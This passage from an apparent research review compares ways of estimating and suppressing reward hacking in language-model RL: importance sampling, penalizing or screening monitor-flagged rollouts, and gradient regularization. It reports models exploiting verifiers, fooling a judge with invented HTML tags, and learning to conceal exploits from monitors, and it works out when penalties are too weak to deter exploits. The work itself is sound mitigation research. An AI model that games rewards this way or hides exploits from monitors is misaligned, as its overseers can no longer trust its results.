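|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

The first three estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. The direct figure at checkpoint 1 is uncertain because it comes from two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, but even the lowest rate compatible with that result is thousands of times the estimate. Later estimates came closer, but those at checkpoints 76 and 228 exceed 100%, so they must be wrong too.

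Importance sampling underestimates the exploit rate when the helper rarely writes the openings that lead to most exploits. Suppose a model starts reasoning about cheating in one answer in a million and exploits the verifier in half of those cases, but also exploits it after ordinary reasoning in 0.03% of answers. A helper that writes only openings about cheating would give an estimate of 0.00005%, about 600 times too low.

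EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, the reasoning for 62.5% of 56 exploits contained no such word, compared with 16.7% of 192 exploits at checkpoint 44. EleutherAI concludes that early exploits looked accidental and only later ones looked deliberate. A word search can miss a plan expressed in other terms, but the change suggests that an exploit can first appear through ordinary variation in code. A monitor that looks for stated intent would probably miss many of these early exploits.

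The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. EleutherAI used how fast the estimates rose over the first few checkpoints to predict which types of exploit would later appear in more than 10% of answers. With three checkpoints, this method ranked every type that later passed 10% above every type that didn't. When Claude wrote the openings used for the estimates, the predictions were about as good as chance.

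This was an easy test because eight of the ten cases in which no exploit emerged came from a control model that had not been trained on exploits. EleutherAI also used supervised fine-tuning on other exploits instead of reinforcement learning, so the studied model did not have to discover a rewarded exploit by sampling it. It is still unknown whether the trend would predict hacking in a reinforcement-learning run.

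Newer methods estimate rare events more accurately, but on simpler targets. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal et al., 2026) adjusts a copy of the model's weights until the event becomes common, while limiting how far the copy drifts from the original. When the event was a certain token appearing in an answer, with a probability between one in a billion and one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, in models with at most about 2.6 billion parameters. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) avoids training a second model by drawing more samples from partial answers that seem likely to lead to the event.

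### Penalizing flagged rollouts or screening them out

A monitor can flag suspected exploits before a training update. *Steering RL Training* compares two uses of these flags. A penalty subtracts reward from a flagged rollout, and screening removes the rollout from both the group average and the update.

The earlier coding example shows the difference. Its three honest solutions and one exploit each score 3.5, and its twelve failures score 0.5. If the monitor flags the exploit, the advantages become:

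| Treatment of the exploit | Each honest solution | Each failure | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.73 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Penalty of 3 | +2.08 | −0.48 | −0.48 |
| Penalty of 4 | +2.04 | −0.41 | −1.22 |
| Screening | +2.00 | −0.50 | no update |

Screening only avoids reinforcing a flagged exploit, while a penalty can make it less likely. This matters when the monitor misses some exploits. If it catches 90%, the remaining 10% still get a positive advantage, which penalties on the caught exploits can outweigh but screening does not counteract.

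Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps, with three random seeds per setting. Models trained without a monitor hacked 79% of test problems. With a perfect monitor, the rate fell to about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with screening. Both methods also produced higher coding accuracy than training in a version of the environment without the loophole, which the researchers had not expected.

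With imperfect monitors, screening failed more often than penalties. Across all the monitors, hacking exceeded 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. At the same monitor accuracy, coding accuracy was 2.3 percentage points higher with screening than with penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). A false alarm under screening only wastes a rollout, but a mistaken penalty trains the model away from whatever the rollout contained. Screening out too many rollouts is also risky. In one run, the monitor removed more than half of them, and the exploits it missed came to dominate the small remaining batch.

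*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a larger follow-up, had less encouraging results. It tested a language-model judge and a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations), using ten seeds per setting and 400 steps. With standard penalties from either monitor, the model still hacked in most runs. Coding accuracy ended slightly above its starting level with the judge and slightly below it with the probe.

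The change of probe probably explains much of the difference. In 2025 the researchers trained the probe on exploits from the same kind of environment, and the model did not hack in any run that used that probe for the penalty. The standard probe in the follow-up was trained on unrelated examples of deception, which makes the test more realistic for a developer who does not yet know the exploit.

Stronger penalties suppressed hacking better but sometimes left the model with almost no correct answers. This happened in 40% of runs when the penalty grew with the monitor's score and was twice the usual size. Training against a monitor can also teach a model to conceal its exploits, so Wong and colleagues recommend screening over penalties when the monitor is a probe.

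### How large a penalty has to be

The reward values show why a penalty can fail. Suppose a monitor flags a share d of exploits and a share f of all other answers, and that a flag costs P points. An exploit then earns 3.5 − dP on average. If honest attempts succeed with probability s, they earn 0.5 + 3s − fP on average. The exploit is the worse option only if

P > 3(1 − s) / (d − f)

With d = 0.9, f = 0.1 and P = 3, exploits earn 0.8. Honest attempts earn 1.25 if they succeed 35% of the time, so the penalty is large enough to make them the better option. On a problem the model can't solve, honest attempts earn only 0.2, so the exploit is still better. *Steering RL Training* gives much the same explanation for a run in which the model hacked despite a 90% accurate monitor.

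Wong and colleagues measured the standard probe at three sensitivity settings, which the formula converts into minimum penalties:

| Exploits flagged | Other answers flagged | Penalty needed if s = 0 | Penalty needed if s = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 0.8% | 25 | 16 |
| 51% | 9.6% | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| 88% | 39.7% | 6.2 | 4.0 |

The standard setup used the middle setting and a penalty of 3, which is below both thresholds. These rates come from a test before training and can change as the model learns, so the formula is only a rough guide.

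It also predicts that a given penalty will work better on easier problems, because s is higher. In the follow-up, all ten unmonitored runs hacked on the standard problems, of which the model initially solved 20%, while six of ten hacked on an easier set, of which it initially solved 49%. Hacking began about 70 steps later on the easier set. With a monitor, hacking was also less frequent on that set. This differs from SimHack's easy-first order, which still included the hard problems later.

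### Gradient regularization

Gradient regularization changes neither the rollouts nor their rewards. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change in the model's weights changes the reward a lot. They therefore maximize

J − γ‖∇J‖²

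where J is the average reward from the verifier, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the weights and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the effect of the penalty, they compute the ordinary gradient g, take a small trial step of size ε along it and compute the gradient g′ there. The update then follows

g − (γ/2)(g′ − g)/ε

If the gradient grows along the trial step, the correction makes the update smaller. Both gradients use the same rollouts, so the correction adds little time. In one setup, generating the answers took 7.4 seconds per step, and regularization lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

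Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics with a weak language-model judge. Without regularization, the smaller model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Test accuracy was:

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
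| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% |

These gains are large, but the models are small and none of the tasks involved code. The researchers also warn that the method could favor an exploit whose reward stays high when the weights change slightly. This might include exploits that work on many prompts in many variants, such as a test function that checks nothing.

The method may do little while an exploit is rare. Suppose a single logit determines the probability p that the model uses an exploit, and the reward is 1 for the exploit and 0 otherwise. The size of the correction relative to the ordinary update is then proportional to p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). This is 0.001 when p is 0.001 and 0.096 when p is 0.2, so the correction slows the exploit's growth almost 100 times as strongly at the higher probability. When p is above one half, the correction speeds up that growth instead. It would affect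 an honest solution with the same probability and reward equally, so the method can selectively slow exploits only if they are sharper than honest solutions in a real model's weights.

That isn't always the case. When Moya and colleagues tried gradient regularization on a small neural network choosing between correct and wrongly accepted answers, the probability of the wrong ones still rose.

### What each measure leaves of useful exploration

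Once the developer has repaired the loopholes found in an audit, the model can explore as widely as before during training, but any exploit the audit missed still earns full reward. In the terminal tasks, different attempts at the same task often produced different exploits, so blocking one could leave others open.

Monitors also leave sampling unchanged, but their false alarms can cancel an honest discovery. Suppose one rollout in a group of 16 solves a hard problem, the other 15 fail, and the monitor flags the solution by mistake. Screening out the solution leaves 15 equal rewards, so the model learns nothing from the group. A penalty of 3 has the same result. A penalty of 4 changes the solution's advantage from +3.87 to −3.87, so training suppresses it. At the most sensitive setting in the table, the probe would wrongly flag about two in five honest discoveries if it flagged them as often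 as other answers.

Higher temperatures or novelty bonuses could make exploits harder for a monitor to detect by producing ones unlike those it was built to recognize. Wong and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and top-p of 0.95 in the follow-up, so they tested their monitors under fairly restricted sampling. Replacing hard problems with easier ones avoids false alarms altogether, but it removes the problems where exploration could discover the most.

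A KL penalty slowed hacking in the UK AI Security Institute's sweep, but it would also hold back a rare honest method. Gradient regularization has no reference model and seems to leave more room for progress on hard problems. Ackermann and colleagues tested it in a mathematics run with a rule-based verifier. On the kinds of question that the model initially solved less than 20% of the time, accuracy without regularization rose from 11.7% to 15.2% by step 250, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. With regularization, it reached 16.2%.
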